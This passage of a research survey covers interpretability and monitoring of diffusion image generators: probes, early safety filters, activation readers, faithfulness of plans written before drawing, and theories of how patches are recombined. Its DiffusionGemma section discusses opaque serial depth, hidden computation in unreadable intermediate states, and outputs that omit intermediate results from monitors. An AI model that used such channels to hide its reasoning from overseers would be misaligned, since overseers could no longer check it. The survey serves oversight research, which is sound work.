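These correlations may exaggerate how well the probes choose between seeds. If a test mixes many prompts, a probe can score well just by detecting which prompts are difficult, which doesn't help it rank seeds for the same prompt. Cui and colleagues also selected test images to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise the correlation. When their probe chose among ten seeds, the average ImageReward score rose only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.1 Dev and from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL.

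Guo and colleagues report a much larger gain for FLUX.1 Dev, from an average of 0.92 across five seeds to 1.79 for the chosen one. But in another of their tests on the same model, choosing from ten seeds gave only about 1.36, and choosing from 100 gave about 1.45. Choosing from more seeds should not give a worse result, so the 1.79 is hard to reconcile with these figures. On four other collections of prompts, the gains were smaller but still substantial, between 0.26 and 0.47.

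Guo and colleagues also decoded the predicted clean image after 20% of the steps and scored it with BLIP-ITM, which rates how well an image matches a text. The rank correlation with the final score was about 0.52, compared with 0.98 for their probe. However, the probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of unfinished generations, while BLIP-ITM was designed for finished images. Early pictures can be useful to a capable model. According to Cui and colleagues, the image-editing system ICEdit chooses between generations by showing an early decoded image to a vision-language model with 72 billion weights, which takes far more computation to run than a small probe.

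### Stopping unsafe images

A safety filter can use the same kind of early prediction to stop a generation before a harmful image exists. *SafeRedir* (2026) reports that detectors using only the noisy latent are right about 50% of the time at early steps, no better than guessing. The detector in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) instead reads features from the expanding side of the U-Net, at a step where the picture still looks like white noise to a person. As with the depth probes, the denoiser has already made some of the content easier to read in these features.

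*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a method that compares the denoiser's activations with and without the prompt. Classifier-free guidance already runs the denoiser both ways, so the comparison requires no extra runs. The researchers use a separate set of safe generations to choose the threshold for stopping, and generations below the threshold continue unchanged.

Other systems work on the latent but train a detector for unfinished images. *FlowGuard* (2026) turns the latent into a rough image with a simple linear decoder, filters out high frequencies and runs a safety classifier at a few early steps. *InGuard* (2026) applies a classifier to the latent itself. The developers had to adapt networks trained on photographs, because latents differ from photographs in resolution, number of channels and distribution of values.

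Stopping unsafe images early saves little computation if most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests would produce an unsafe image, and a detector stops all ten after 20% of the steps. This saves 10 × 0.8 = 8 full generations, or 0.8% of the total. The false alarm rate matters more than this saving. If the detector also stops 2% of the 990 harmless generations by mistake, it blocks about 20 harmless images, twice the number of unsafe ones.

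### Asking questions about an unfinished image

Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model on activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It can answer open-ended questions, while quality probes and safety filters each check for one fixed property.

Their activation reader is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small convolutional network compresses the activations at 1,024 image positions into 64 tokens, and the language model receives these tokens along with the question. The researchers trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step generation, using images from 500,000 prompts with about five questions for each. Each reader took about nine days to train on one graphics processor.

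The test used 1,000 new images with 6,000 questions, half about things the prompt specified and half about details it left open. For comparison, an image reader, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, saw the decoded prediction of the clean image from the same step. The activation reader was more accurate at all three steps on both kinds of question. These are the results at step 6:

| Information given to the reader | Specified in the prompt | Left open by the prompt |
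|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from mismatched generations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Decoded image (vision-language model) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Activations from the right image | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The first two rows are controls that use the activation reader. They show that many of its answers come from the activations of the particular image rather than from what images usually contain.

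The reader's accuracy on open details improved as the generation went on. Between steps 6 and 21, it improved much more for textures, exact identities, clothing, hair and colours than for placement, the presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint. Answers about material and colour improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and answers about the number of objects mainly between steps 13 and 21. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer at an early step doesn't show that the information was missing, because the reader may have failed to extract it.

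### Using the reader to change the image

The researchers also used the activation reader to edit images. They trained a LoRA, a small addition to the generator's weights, to make the reader give a chosen answer at step 6, such as "pencil" when asked about the medium. For comparison, they trained another LoRA using the image reader's answers and tested Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns an edit from pairs of text descriptions.

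A stronger edit is more likely to succeed but also changes more of the picture, so the researchers compared success rates under three limits on the average visual change, measured with a tool called DreamSim. The table gives averages over eight attributes, including four artistic styles, rain and golden-hour light.

| Limit on visual change | Activation reader | Image reader | Concept Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
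| 0.3 | 40.6% | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 67.6% | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 31.2% | 75.8% |

The activation reader beat Concept Sliders by a large margin at the tightest limit and a small one at the loosest. The researchers used only 32 test prompts per attribute and chose the edit strengths for all three methods using those same prompts, so the success rates are probably somewhat too high.

The reader can also help find the components that control an attribute. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components together, instead of testing them one at a time. The researchers ranked 1,375 attention and MLP components by their estimated effect on the reader's answer to a question, such as whether a door is red or blue. They then copied the outputs of the highest-ranked components from one generation into the other at every step.

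Swapping the four components ranked highest by the activation reader changed the attribute in 56.2% of 80 image pairs, compared with 32.5% for the image reader's top four and 7.5% for four random components. With 32 components, the figures rose to 86.3%, 60.0% and 12.5%. With four components, the two readers did equally well when the attribute was the main subject, but for artistic style the activation reader's choices succeeded in 8 of 16 pairs and the image reader's in one.

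In another test, which didn't involve the image reader, the researchers trained edits that could act on only eight components. Edits to the eight ranked highest for the chosen attribute succeeded in 34.4% of images, compared with 16.9% for components ranked highly for a different attribute and 8.1% for random ones. The reader therefore identifies components that influence the image, and this conclusion doesn't depend on its lead over the image reader.

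### How fair was the comparison?

That lead may partly reflect training, since only the activation reader had trained on unfinished generations. Suppose a noisy image has a 60% chance of becoming a red door and a 40% chance of becoming a blue one. In a model that works on pixels, the best prediction is a reddish purple. An ordinary vision-language model would probably answer "purple", but one trained on such predictions could learn that this shade usually becomes red. A fairer test would train the image reader on the same questions, using the decoded images from step 6. *FlowGuard* shows that building a classifier for unfinished images is practical.

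Even with perfect training, the image reader could still be at a disadvantage. If a door is certain to be mid-grey in one case, and equally likely to be black or white in another, the predicted pixel is the same grey in both, so nobody could use that pixel to distinguish the two cases. The activations could represent the difference, but these experiments don't test whether they do.

Joint attention also mixes information from the prompt into the image positions, and that information alone could explain the activation reader's advantage on questions about the prompt. Anyone monitoring a generation can read the prompt instead, which works better. Language models given the prompt answered about 80% to 90% of these questions correctly.

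Questions about details that the prompt leaves open are therefore a better test. Yamamoto and colleagues gave the image reader both the prompt and the decoded image, and it still did worse than the activation reader at all three steps, so simple access to the prompt doesn't explain the gap. But a reader trained on many images from one generator can learn the generator's tendencies, such as the colour it usually gives a capital letter when the prompt doesn't specify one. Training a reader on prompts without activations would show how much these tendencies contribute.

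The evidence also comes from one generator at one resolution, with one training run for each reader. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training questions and judged the answers in the main test. The researchers repeated the test at step 6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and the table above shows its scores. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of the activation reader's answers, but the researchers did not check the judgments against human ones.

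The results support using activations for early monitoring, at least with current tools. They don't establish how much a well-trained reader could learn from the images alone.

### Readable states in a text generator

Google DeepMind studied a similar question in DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that writes text. An ordinary language model produces one token after another, while DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole block over as many as 48 denoising steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand its intermediate states, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those states to work out how it reached its result.

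They measured the potential for hidden computation with opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. This depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through a readable state. Operations that can run at the same time don't add to the depth. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair.

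In an ordinary language model, the count restarts at every token because people can read the tokens. DiffusionGemma passes the canvas of tokens from one step to the next, along with a list of numbers for each position. This list is a blend of the representations of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If people can't read the blend, the count continues through all 48 steps.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
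|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The model usually needs only 12 to 16 steps, so the depth in the unreadable case would typically be about a third of the figure shown.

Engels and colleagues supported the lower count with two experiments. First, they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% in each blend and replaced the rest with a uniform background. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so on average the model didn't need the discarded information. Second, they examined the tokens above this threshold in responses to 800 user prompts. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one. Most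 of the blend therefore consisted of guesses about the finished text, though the researchers acknowledge that the other tokens could contain hidden reasoning.

Algorithmic transparency was harder to achieve. When asked for the number of squares between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, DiffusionGemma first predicted 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. Another prompt asked for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" replaced a final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and only then replaced it, so the finished text didn't show that intermediate result.

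DiffusionGemma scored about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of whether a monitor can detect specified behaviour from the model's written output. But the responses in these tests covered several canvases, which the model writes one after another like an ordinary language model, so the tests could miss problems within a single canvas.

### What would make a noisy latent readable?

These papers don't apply the same count to image generators, so the estimate here comes from analysis, not experiment. If one run of the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has depth D, a 28-step generation has an opaque depth of about 28D when the states between steps are unreadable, but only about D when they are readable. Guidance adds a second run at each step, but this barely increases the depth because the two runs can happen at the same time.

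The noisy latent has a part that people can look at and a part that they can't:

x_t = αx̂_0 + σε̂

The predicted clean image x̂_0 can go through the decoder, but the estimated noise ε̂ looks like static. To copy the DiffusionGemma experiment, a researcher would discard the unreadable part and check whether generation still works. The sampling formula from the first section already allows this. Setting s = σ_next removes the term with the estimated noise and leaves

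x_next = α_next x̂_0 + σ_next z

where z is fresh random noise. The random numbers carry nothing over from the previous step, so all the information passed on must go through the predicted clean image. If the results were as good as before, the first requirement for a readable state would be met.

An ordinary denoiser would probably fail this test at early steps because its predictions are averages. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to end up black (−1) or white (1), so its predicted value is 0. At α_next = 0.6, this pixel's values in noisy versions of real images would be centred on −0.6 or 0.6, but its value in the new state would be centred on 0. The discarded noise estimate would have helped to preserve the difference. Later predictions are sharper, so later states might pass. If the states produced by the first nine steps failed and all the others passed, the longest unreadable stretch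 would be ten steps, with a depth of 10D.

The picture must also contain no important information that people can't see, such as faint patterns that a later run of the denoiser might respond to. To test for this, a researcher could decode the predicted image, remove barely visible differences, encode it again and continue denoising. This would correspond to removing the improbable tokens in DiffusionGemma.

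Finally, the visible content has to be informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use a state to answer questions about the computation. Yamamoto and colleagues' results amount to a rough version of this test for images. At step 6, the image reader correctly answered only 43.5% of questions about open details, which is weak evidence that the picture is readable at that step. A better-trained reader might change this assessment.

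*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard that depends on how a model was built and trained. The standard accepts images as a medium people can understand, but the model must have learned from the start to produce such outputs at the point in question, and developers must not extend those outputs to new kinds of data. The standard excludes mixtures of several tokens, so DiffusionGemma's blends seem to fail it. An early predicted image that averages several possible pictures has a similar problem.

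The same standard rules out training that sends gradients from later steps back through the state, because the model could then learn to store information there in a form people can't read. Ordinary diffusion training meets the standard, since each training example involves one noise level and one run of the denoiser, but fine-tuning that backpropagates through several steps would not.

A generator with a low count can still be hard to understand. A one-step model has a depth of only D because it has no intermediate states to inspect. Even 27 perfectly readable images between the steps would provide only variable transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a language model's written reasoning can explain its answer because the model learned from people who wrote down their reasons. Intermediate images contain no such reasons.

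## Other image generators and designs meant to be readable

Some image generators produce text that resembles reasoning before they produce an image. Others build the image in a different order from a diffusion model, which changes what a viewer can see while the image is being made. A few researchers have redesigned the diffusion model to make part of it readable.

### Generators that work in one pass

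The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real. Like a one-step distilled diffusion model, the generator produces no partly finished images to inspect, so researchers had to study its activations.

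In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared each unit (one channel of a layer) with the outlines of objects in the finished pictures. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours, materials and shapes, with an intersection over union of 0.34. People also described what activated each of the 512 units in one layer, and for 201 units, at least half of the people used the same word.

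The researchers then switched off units in a generator of conference rooms. Switching off one set of 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed curtains or windows, but switching off units for tables and chairs only made them smaller. Switching on "door" units added a door that suited the building, but had no effect in the sky. Later layers apparently suppressed the signal there, though the researchers could not explain how.

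They also identified 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones.

### Images made token by token

In an autoregressive image generator, a tokenizer divides the image into a grid and represents each cell with a token from a fixed codebook. The generator predicts these tokens one at a time, usually row by row, and a decoder turns them into pixels, as *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) explains.

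With a 32 × 32 grid, the generator has produced only the top half of the picture after 512 tokens. That half is sharp and nearly final, because the generator doesn't revise its tokens. A diffusion model at a comparable point shows a blurred version of the whole picture. If the prompt asks for a dog above a cat, the half-finished sequence might show a complete dog without any sign of whether a cat will follow.

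The tokens are hard to interpret. According to *Understand Before You Generate* (2025), tokenizers learn mainly to compress and reconstruct images, so a transformed picture of the same object may receive entirely different tokens. A person therefore can't read a token as "ear" or "fur". The paper also studied the generators with attention maps and linear probes, and found that they rely mostly on neighbouring tokens and on the label or prompt, so small errors in those neighbours can build up.

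Newer models predict the whole image at a coarse scale and then add detail at finer ones. Infinity, one of these next-scale models, uses ten scales for a 512 × 512 pixel image. Its intermediate pictures also go from coarse to fine, but the model picks particular tokens at each scale, so an early picture should show one possible layout instead of an average of several.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, studied where a concept enters such models. For every layer, scale and image position, they measured how much information the position takes from the concept's words, much as *FairFlow* does. They found that concepts first enter at coarse scales and at only a few positions. To test these places, they replaced the text input there with input from a neutral prompt, such as "a person" instead of "The Batman".

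Intervening at the top 5% of places reduced detections of nudity in Infinity's images from 211 to 55 over 4,703 test prompts. It also damaged unrelated images, raising FID on ordinary captions from 29.3 to 52.4, so these places affect other content as well as nudity. Fine-tuning the model only at the selected places left 75 detections but kept FID at 29.9.

### Plans written before drawing

BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images, can write a passage of reasoning before it starts denoising an image. This text is easy to read, but it explains the image only if the image depends on it.

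Developers often justify these plans by comparing images made with and without them. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025), a report on another model of this kind, reports a marked improvement in its example images. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) measured a gain of 6.1 points out of 100 for BAGEL and 7.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, but no significant gain for a system based on Qwen-Image-Edit. A higher score doesn't show that the image follows the plan, because the extra text could help in other ways.

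Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, checked the plan and the picture separately. Their prompts require reasoning, such as working out how many objects remain after several additions and removals. BAGEL's reasoning reached the right answer in 93.4% of cases, but only 17.8% of its images were correct. In at least three quarters of cases, the image was wrong even though the text was right.

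BAGEL's reasoning ends with a refined prompt that describes the intended image. When the researchers gave the model this prompt without the original request or the intermediate thoughts, accuracy rose to 62.6%. Length explains little of the difference, since repeating the refined prompt eight times lowered accuracy only to 56.6%. The intermediate thoughts received more than half as much attention as the refined prompt, so discarded numbers and earlier states of the scene may interfere with the final description. In further tests, including the preceding reasoning lowered accuracy even when the refined prompt stayed the same.

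The other seven models also did better with the refined prompt alone. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni scored 5.0% without reasoning, 6.8% with it and 14.4% with the refined prompt, so the improvement its developers describe doesn't extend to these harder tasks.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested how the image depends on the plan by replacing or editing the plan while keeping the prompt and seeds fixed. They used BAGEL, the autoregressive generator T2I-R1, and SDXL, which received plans written by the language model Qwen3-8B.

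In one experiment, the prompts described an object without naming it. On a scale from 0 to 2, BAGEL scored 0.87 without a plan. A plan BAGEL wrote itself, averaging 131 words, raised the score by 0.40, while general photographic advice of similar length lowered it by 0.05. A single sentence from Qwen3-8B that named the subject and gave a few details raised the score by 0.34. Most of the plan's benefit therefore seems to come from identifying what to draw.

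For the editing test, the researchers wrote plans for 20 scenes. One plan asked for a green watering can, two potted plants, a glass jar to the left of the can and no cat. They changed one detail at a time and generated three images per scene. The table gives the increase in the share of images that showed the new detail.

| Change to the plan | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
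| Number of objects, from two to five | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Position, from left to right | 0.20 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Absent object becomes present | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The images usually showed the colour stated in the plan but rarely the stated number. Ruling out an object could even make it more likely to appear. BAGEL left out the unwanted object in 70% of images when the plan ruled it out, compared with 83% when the plan didn't mention it. The position result for T2I-R1 is harder to interpret. Editing the position changed many images, but stating a position made the correct arrangement only 7 percentage points more likely than leaving it out.

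Most of these failures come from the image generator rather than the plan. When the researchers moved the same sentences into BAGEL's prompt, 43% of images showed the correct number of objects, compared with 35% when the number was in the plan and 18% when it was in neither.

In SDXL, part of the plan may never reach the denoiser, because the text encoder processes only 77 tokens. Xu and colleagues cut off the text beyond that limit and regenerated 286 images, and 272 were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. Someone reading the full plan could therefore find reasons in it that had no effect on the image.

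The edited plans were also more specific than BAGEL's own plans for the 20 scenes, which never included a left or right position and included a number only twice. Plans with coordinates, such as those of the system GoT, might control layout better, but Xu and colleagues did not test them. Outsiders can't run this kind of test on closed products with thinking modes unless the developer lets them replace the plan.

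### Blur and masks instead of noise

Cold Diffusion, a method that Arpit Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the intermediate states easier to look at. It replaces noise with another kind of damage, such as blurring or masking, and trains a network to restore the original image. The intermediate states are then blurry pictures that gradually sharpen, or pictures with some parts visible and the rest blank.

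If D(x, t) is image x with the amount of damage for step t, the update is

x_next = x_t − D(x̂_0, t) + D(x̂_0, t_next)

Suppose blur reduces a wave pattern to 20% of its original strength at the current step and 30% at the next. If the network predicts a final strength of 1.0 and the pattern's current strength is 0.25, its next strength is 0.25 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.35. The blurred prediction alone would give 0.30. The extra 0.05 carries over from the current step, so the state can contain information that the predicted image doesn't.

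Another problem is that complete blurring leaves only an average colour, so a deterministic process would produce just one picture for each average colour. Bansal and colleagues added a little random noise to the starting image, which increased variety and improved quality. Differences in this noise that a viewer would hardly notice can therefore change which face the generator produces. Their blur-based generator also produced worse images than the noise-based ones they compared it with.

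### Diffusion with visual prototypes

Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli (2025), in *Patronus*, keep the noise but give the denoiser a readable description of the image. The description consists of scores for learned visual patterns, called prototypes. For a face of 64 × 64 pixels, a small encoder turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a list of 128 numbers. It compares these lists with 100 prototypes of the same length and finds the closest patch for each prototype. If d² is the squared distance to that patch, the score is

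s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + c))

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A close match with d² = 0.1 scores about 2.4, and a poor one with d² = 3 scores about 0.29.

The denoiser receives all 100 scores at every step, along with the noisy image. The encoder, prototypes and denoiser train together on the usual noise-prediction objective, without labels. To find out what a prototype represents, the researchers raise its score, generate a new image and cut out the patch that best matches the prototype. They labelled some prototypes "curly hair" and "white collar" this way, but couldn't find a clear label for others. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, likewise warns that prototypes in a network aren't automatically interpretable.

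The matching patch shows where a pattern appears. Weng and colleagues find out when it appears by applying the encoder to the predicted clean image at each step. In one example, with steps counted down from 1,000 at pure noise, the white collar became noticeable around step 700 and the curly hair around step 200. This fits the usual order from coarse to fine, although the denoiser had the curly-hair score from the beginning.

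The researchers also tested whether prototypes can reveal a shortcut, an accidental association that a model learns from its data. They selected training photographs in which everyone with blond or brown hair smiled and nobody with black hair did. When they raised the score of a black-hair prototype in the resulting model, smiling faces stopped smiling. The method exposed the association they had planted, but they showed the effect on only a few faces. They also used attribute labels to choose the relevant prototypes, so an unknown shortcut would be harder to find.

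The test also shows that a short label can be incomplete. The "black hair" prototype affected the mouth too, and weakening a prototype for heavy eye make-up made glasses appear.

### What the scores control, and what they cost

Changing the prototype scores in Patronus changes the image, so the scores are part of how the model generates it. *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026) uses prototypes only to explain generated MRI scans, by linking them to representative training images. These links are useful for comparison but don't show that the generator relied on the prototypes.

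Even in Patronus, the scores determine only some of the content. When the researchers kept the scores fixed and changed the starting noise, most recognisable features stayed the same, but a person's hat changed style. When Patronus makes an image from scratch, a second diffusion model supplies the scores. A high curly-hair score explains the curls, but explaining the score requires understanding the second model, which is just as hard to inspect.

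The second model also affects image quality. The table gives FID scores (lower is better) from the 2025 version of the work. DiffAE and InfoDiffusion are earlier diffusion models that also use an encoder to describe the image.

| Training images | Patronus | Patronus with scores from real images | DiffAE | InfoDiffusion (better of two results) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 14.6 | 4.8 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
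| FFHQ faces | 37.3 | 24.1 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 32.9 | 8.0 | 32.1 | 31.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 14.7 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 7.4 |

Patronus does much better when its scores are taken from real test images, but this is an easier task. When it has to generate the scores too, it beats the earlier models only on CelebA. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary diffusion model without an encoder, so we don't know how much the readable scores reduce performance, if at all. Weng and colleagues argue mathematically that training the encoder together with the denoiser does no harm, but their argument compares successive versions of the encoder, not Patronus with a model that has no encoder.

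The design is also much less general than a text-to-image system. The experiments use small images from narrow collections, and the model doesn't take prompts. Each prototype describes a patch, so traits that involve the whole face, such as age, are hard to find in any single prototype. Concept-bottleneck generators would instead use concepts that people name in advance. Nobody would have to guess at labels, but someone would have to choose and label the concepts. There is little evidence yet on how well this works for diffusion models.

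Patronus makes one of the denoiser's inputs readable but leaves the denoiser itself an ordinary network. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, changes the denoiser by building a text-to-image model from B-cos layers. The output of a B-cos network can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs, so researchers can calculate how much each input contributed. But the weights also depend on the inputs, so the sum doesn't explain why a particular word received a large weight.

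## What an image owes to the training data

Readable scores and weighted sums describe what a model does during one generation. A picture can also be explained by the training images that influenced it. For a hypothetical denoiser that has learned its task perfectly, a short formula gives those images exactly.

### The ideal denoiser

An ideal denoiser predicts an average of the possible clean images. With a finite training set, the only candidates are the training images x_1 to x_N, and the average is

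x̂_0 = sum over all training images of w_i x_i

where each weight w_i is proportional to

exp(−‖x_t − αx_i‖²/2σ²)

The double bars mean adding up the squared differences over all pixels. The weights add up to 1, and a training image has a large weight if its faded copy, αx_i, is close to the noisy state.

Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the training set contains one black pixel (−1) and one white pixel (+1). At α = 0.6 and σ = 0.8, a noisy value of 0.3 is 0.9 away from the faded black pixel and 0.3 away from the faded white one. The exponentials are exp(−0.81/1.28) = 0.53 and exp(−0.09/1.28) = 0.93, so the weights are 0.36 and 0.64. The prediction, calculated from the unrounded weights, is 0.27, a grey that neither training image contains.

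The grey doesn't last. A deterministic sampler continues like this:

| α | σ | Noisy value | Weight of black | Weight of white | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.49 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 1.00 |

Moving towards white raises the weight of white, which pulls the next state further towards white. With full-size images, the same feedback ends at a single training image. A model that learned the ideal denoiser perfectly could therefore only reproduce images from its training set, and attribution would be trivial.

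Trained diffusion models make new images, so they must fall short of their training objective in some useful way. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) worked out what that shortfall might be.

### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied small convolutional networks. Each output pixel in these networks depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the input, a property called locality. The networks also apply the same weights everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called translational equivariance. Both properties prevent the networks from learning the ideal denoiser, and Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser possible for a network with these properties.

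Equivariance alone adds little, because the denoiser could then produce only shifted copies of its training images. Locality has a much larger effect. A local denoiser computes a separate set of weights for each pixel, based only on the patch around it.

Suppose the images now have two pixels, and the training set contains an all-black image (−1, −1) and an all-white one (+1, +1). The noisy state is (0.3, −0.1), with α and σ as before. The ideal denoiser compares the noisy state with whole training images, gives the white one a weight of 0.59 and predicts 0.19 for both pixels. A denoiser that treats each pixel separately predicts 0.27 for the left pixel and −0.09 for the right one. If it keeps denoising this way, the left pixel becomes white and the right one black, which produces an image that isn't in the training set.

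When the denoiser is both local and equivariant, a patch can also come from any position in a training image. The denoiser compares the noisy patch around each pixel with every training patch of the same size, then averages the central pixels of those training patches using the same exponential weights. A training set of 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels has about 51 million such patches. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

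In the simplest example, the training set has one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel in a finished image is black or white and matches the majority colour in the patch around it. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, and each stripe can be either colour. A picture 32 pixels wide fits 16 such stripes, so these two training images allow at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different pictures.

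### How closely the formula matches trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli took only the patch size at each step from the trained networks. The patches start large and shrink as the noise decreases. The researchers then gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images. The table shows the median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula predicts, where 1 is a perfect match.

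| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

(The abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10.) For the U-Net trained on faces, the version of the formula that matched best takes patches only from the same position in the training images. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places across those images, and the U-Net's receptive field is large enough for the network to determine a pixel's position.

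The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so different parts of the picture develop into legs without information about how many legs already exist.

The match is weaker for networks with self-attention, which connects distant parts of the picture. On CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the outputs of a U-Net with self-attention with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In most of these images, the network seemed to turn the formula's patch mosaic into a coherent object with a smoother background. Others bore little visible resemblance to the prediction. All these tests used tiny images, without prompts or latents. The physicist Giulio Biroli said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*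 that the work was a very important part of the story but not all of it.

### Locality without convolution

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training images. Nearby pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while distant ones are only weakly related, so a denoiser should learn to rely on nearby pixels even if its design doesn't favor them.

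A linear denoiser for two pixels illustrates this. Suppose both pixels have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and s = σ/α is the strength of the noise relative to the image. After division of the noisy values by α, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives the second one a weight of

ρs² / ((1 + s²)² − ρ²)

At s = 1, this weight is 0.28 for a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9, but only 0.03 for a distant pixel with ρ = 0.1. At s = 0.1, even the close neighbour's weight falls to 0.04. The useful neighbourhood is small and shrinks as the noise decreases, even though the formula doesn't include convolution.

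Lukoianov and colleagues found almost identical patterns of locality in a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and a linear denoiser for the same data. When they added a W-shaped pattern of correlations to training images, a model trained on those images became sensitive to a W-shaped set of pixels instead of a compact neighbourhood. Architecture alone can't easily explain this, though it may still affect how much of the pattern a network learns.

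Images could consist of recombined patches whichever explanation of locality is right. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) extended the theory to U-Nets with self-attention and to diffusion transformers. Early in training, its local formula predicted individual images from these networks with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. The match was best after 10 to 30 passes through the training set and then slowly declined, so the formula describes something the networks learn first and later partly move away from.

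The patches have to shrink as the noise decreases. Suppose a noisy patch carries I bits of information about which training image it came from. Out of N training images, roughly N/2^I remain plausible. With 50,000 images and 10 bits, about 49 remain, and the denoiser averages over them. At 15.6 bits only one remains, and the denoiser copies its answer from that image. With less noise, each pixel carries more information, so the patch must contain fewer pixels to stay below this limit. In one test at a fixed noise level, patches 7 pixels wide worked best. With patches 15 pixels wide, the denoiser restored a training image perfectly but did poorly on a new one.

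### An independent comparison

In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) tested the competing formulas against one another. They reimplemented each one and compared its images with those that NCSN++, a standard diffusion network, generated from the same 1,000 samples of starting noise. In their own version, a pixel's influence fades gradually instead of stopping at the edge of a patch. They fitted this version to a second trained network, DDPM++, and added generated images to the training patches. The table gives r² for two collections. A negative value means predicting a single average value would have been more accurate.

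| Method | CIFAR-10 | AFHQ animal faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from the same position | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from any position | 0.66 | not tested |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, fitted version | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| DDPM++, a second trained network | 0.93 | 0.85 |

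The linear denoiser's score is awkward for the patch theory. The denoiser uses only the average image and the correlations between pixels, not individual training images, yet it scored higher than every formula that hadn't been fitted to a network. Much of a high r² may therefore come from broad areas of light and colour, which average statistics can predict. However, its images were oversaturated, and its squared error on CIFAR-10 was higher than that of Lukoianov and colleagues' formula.

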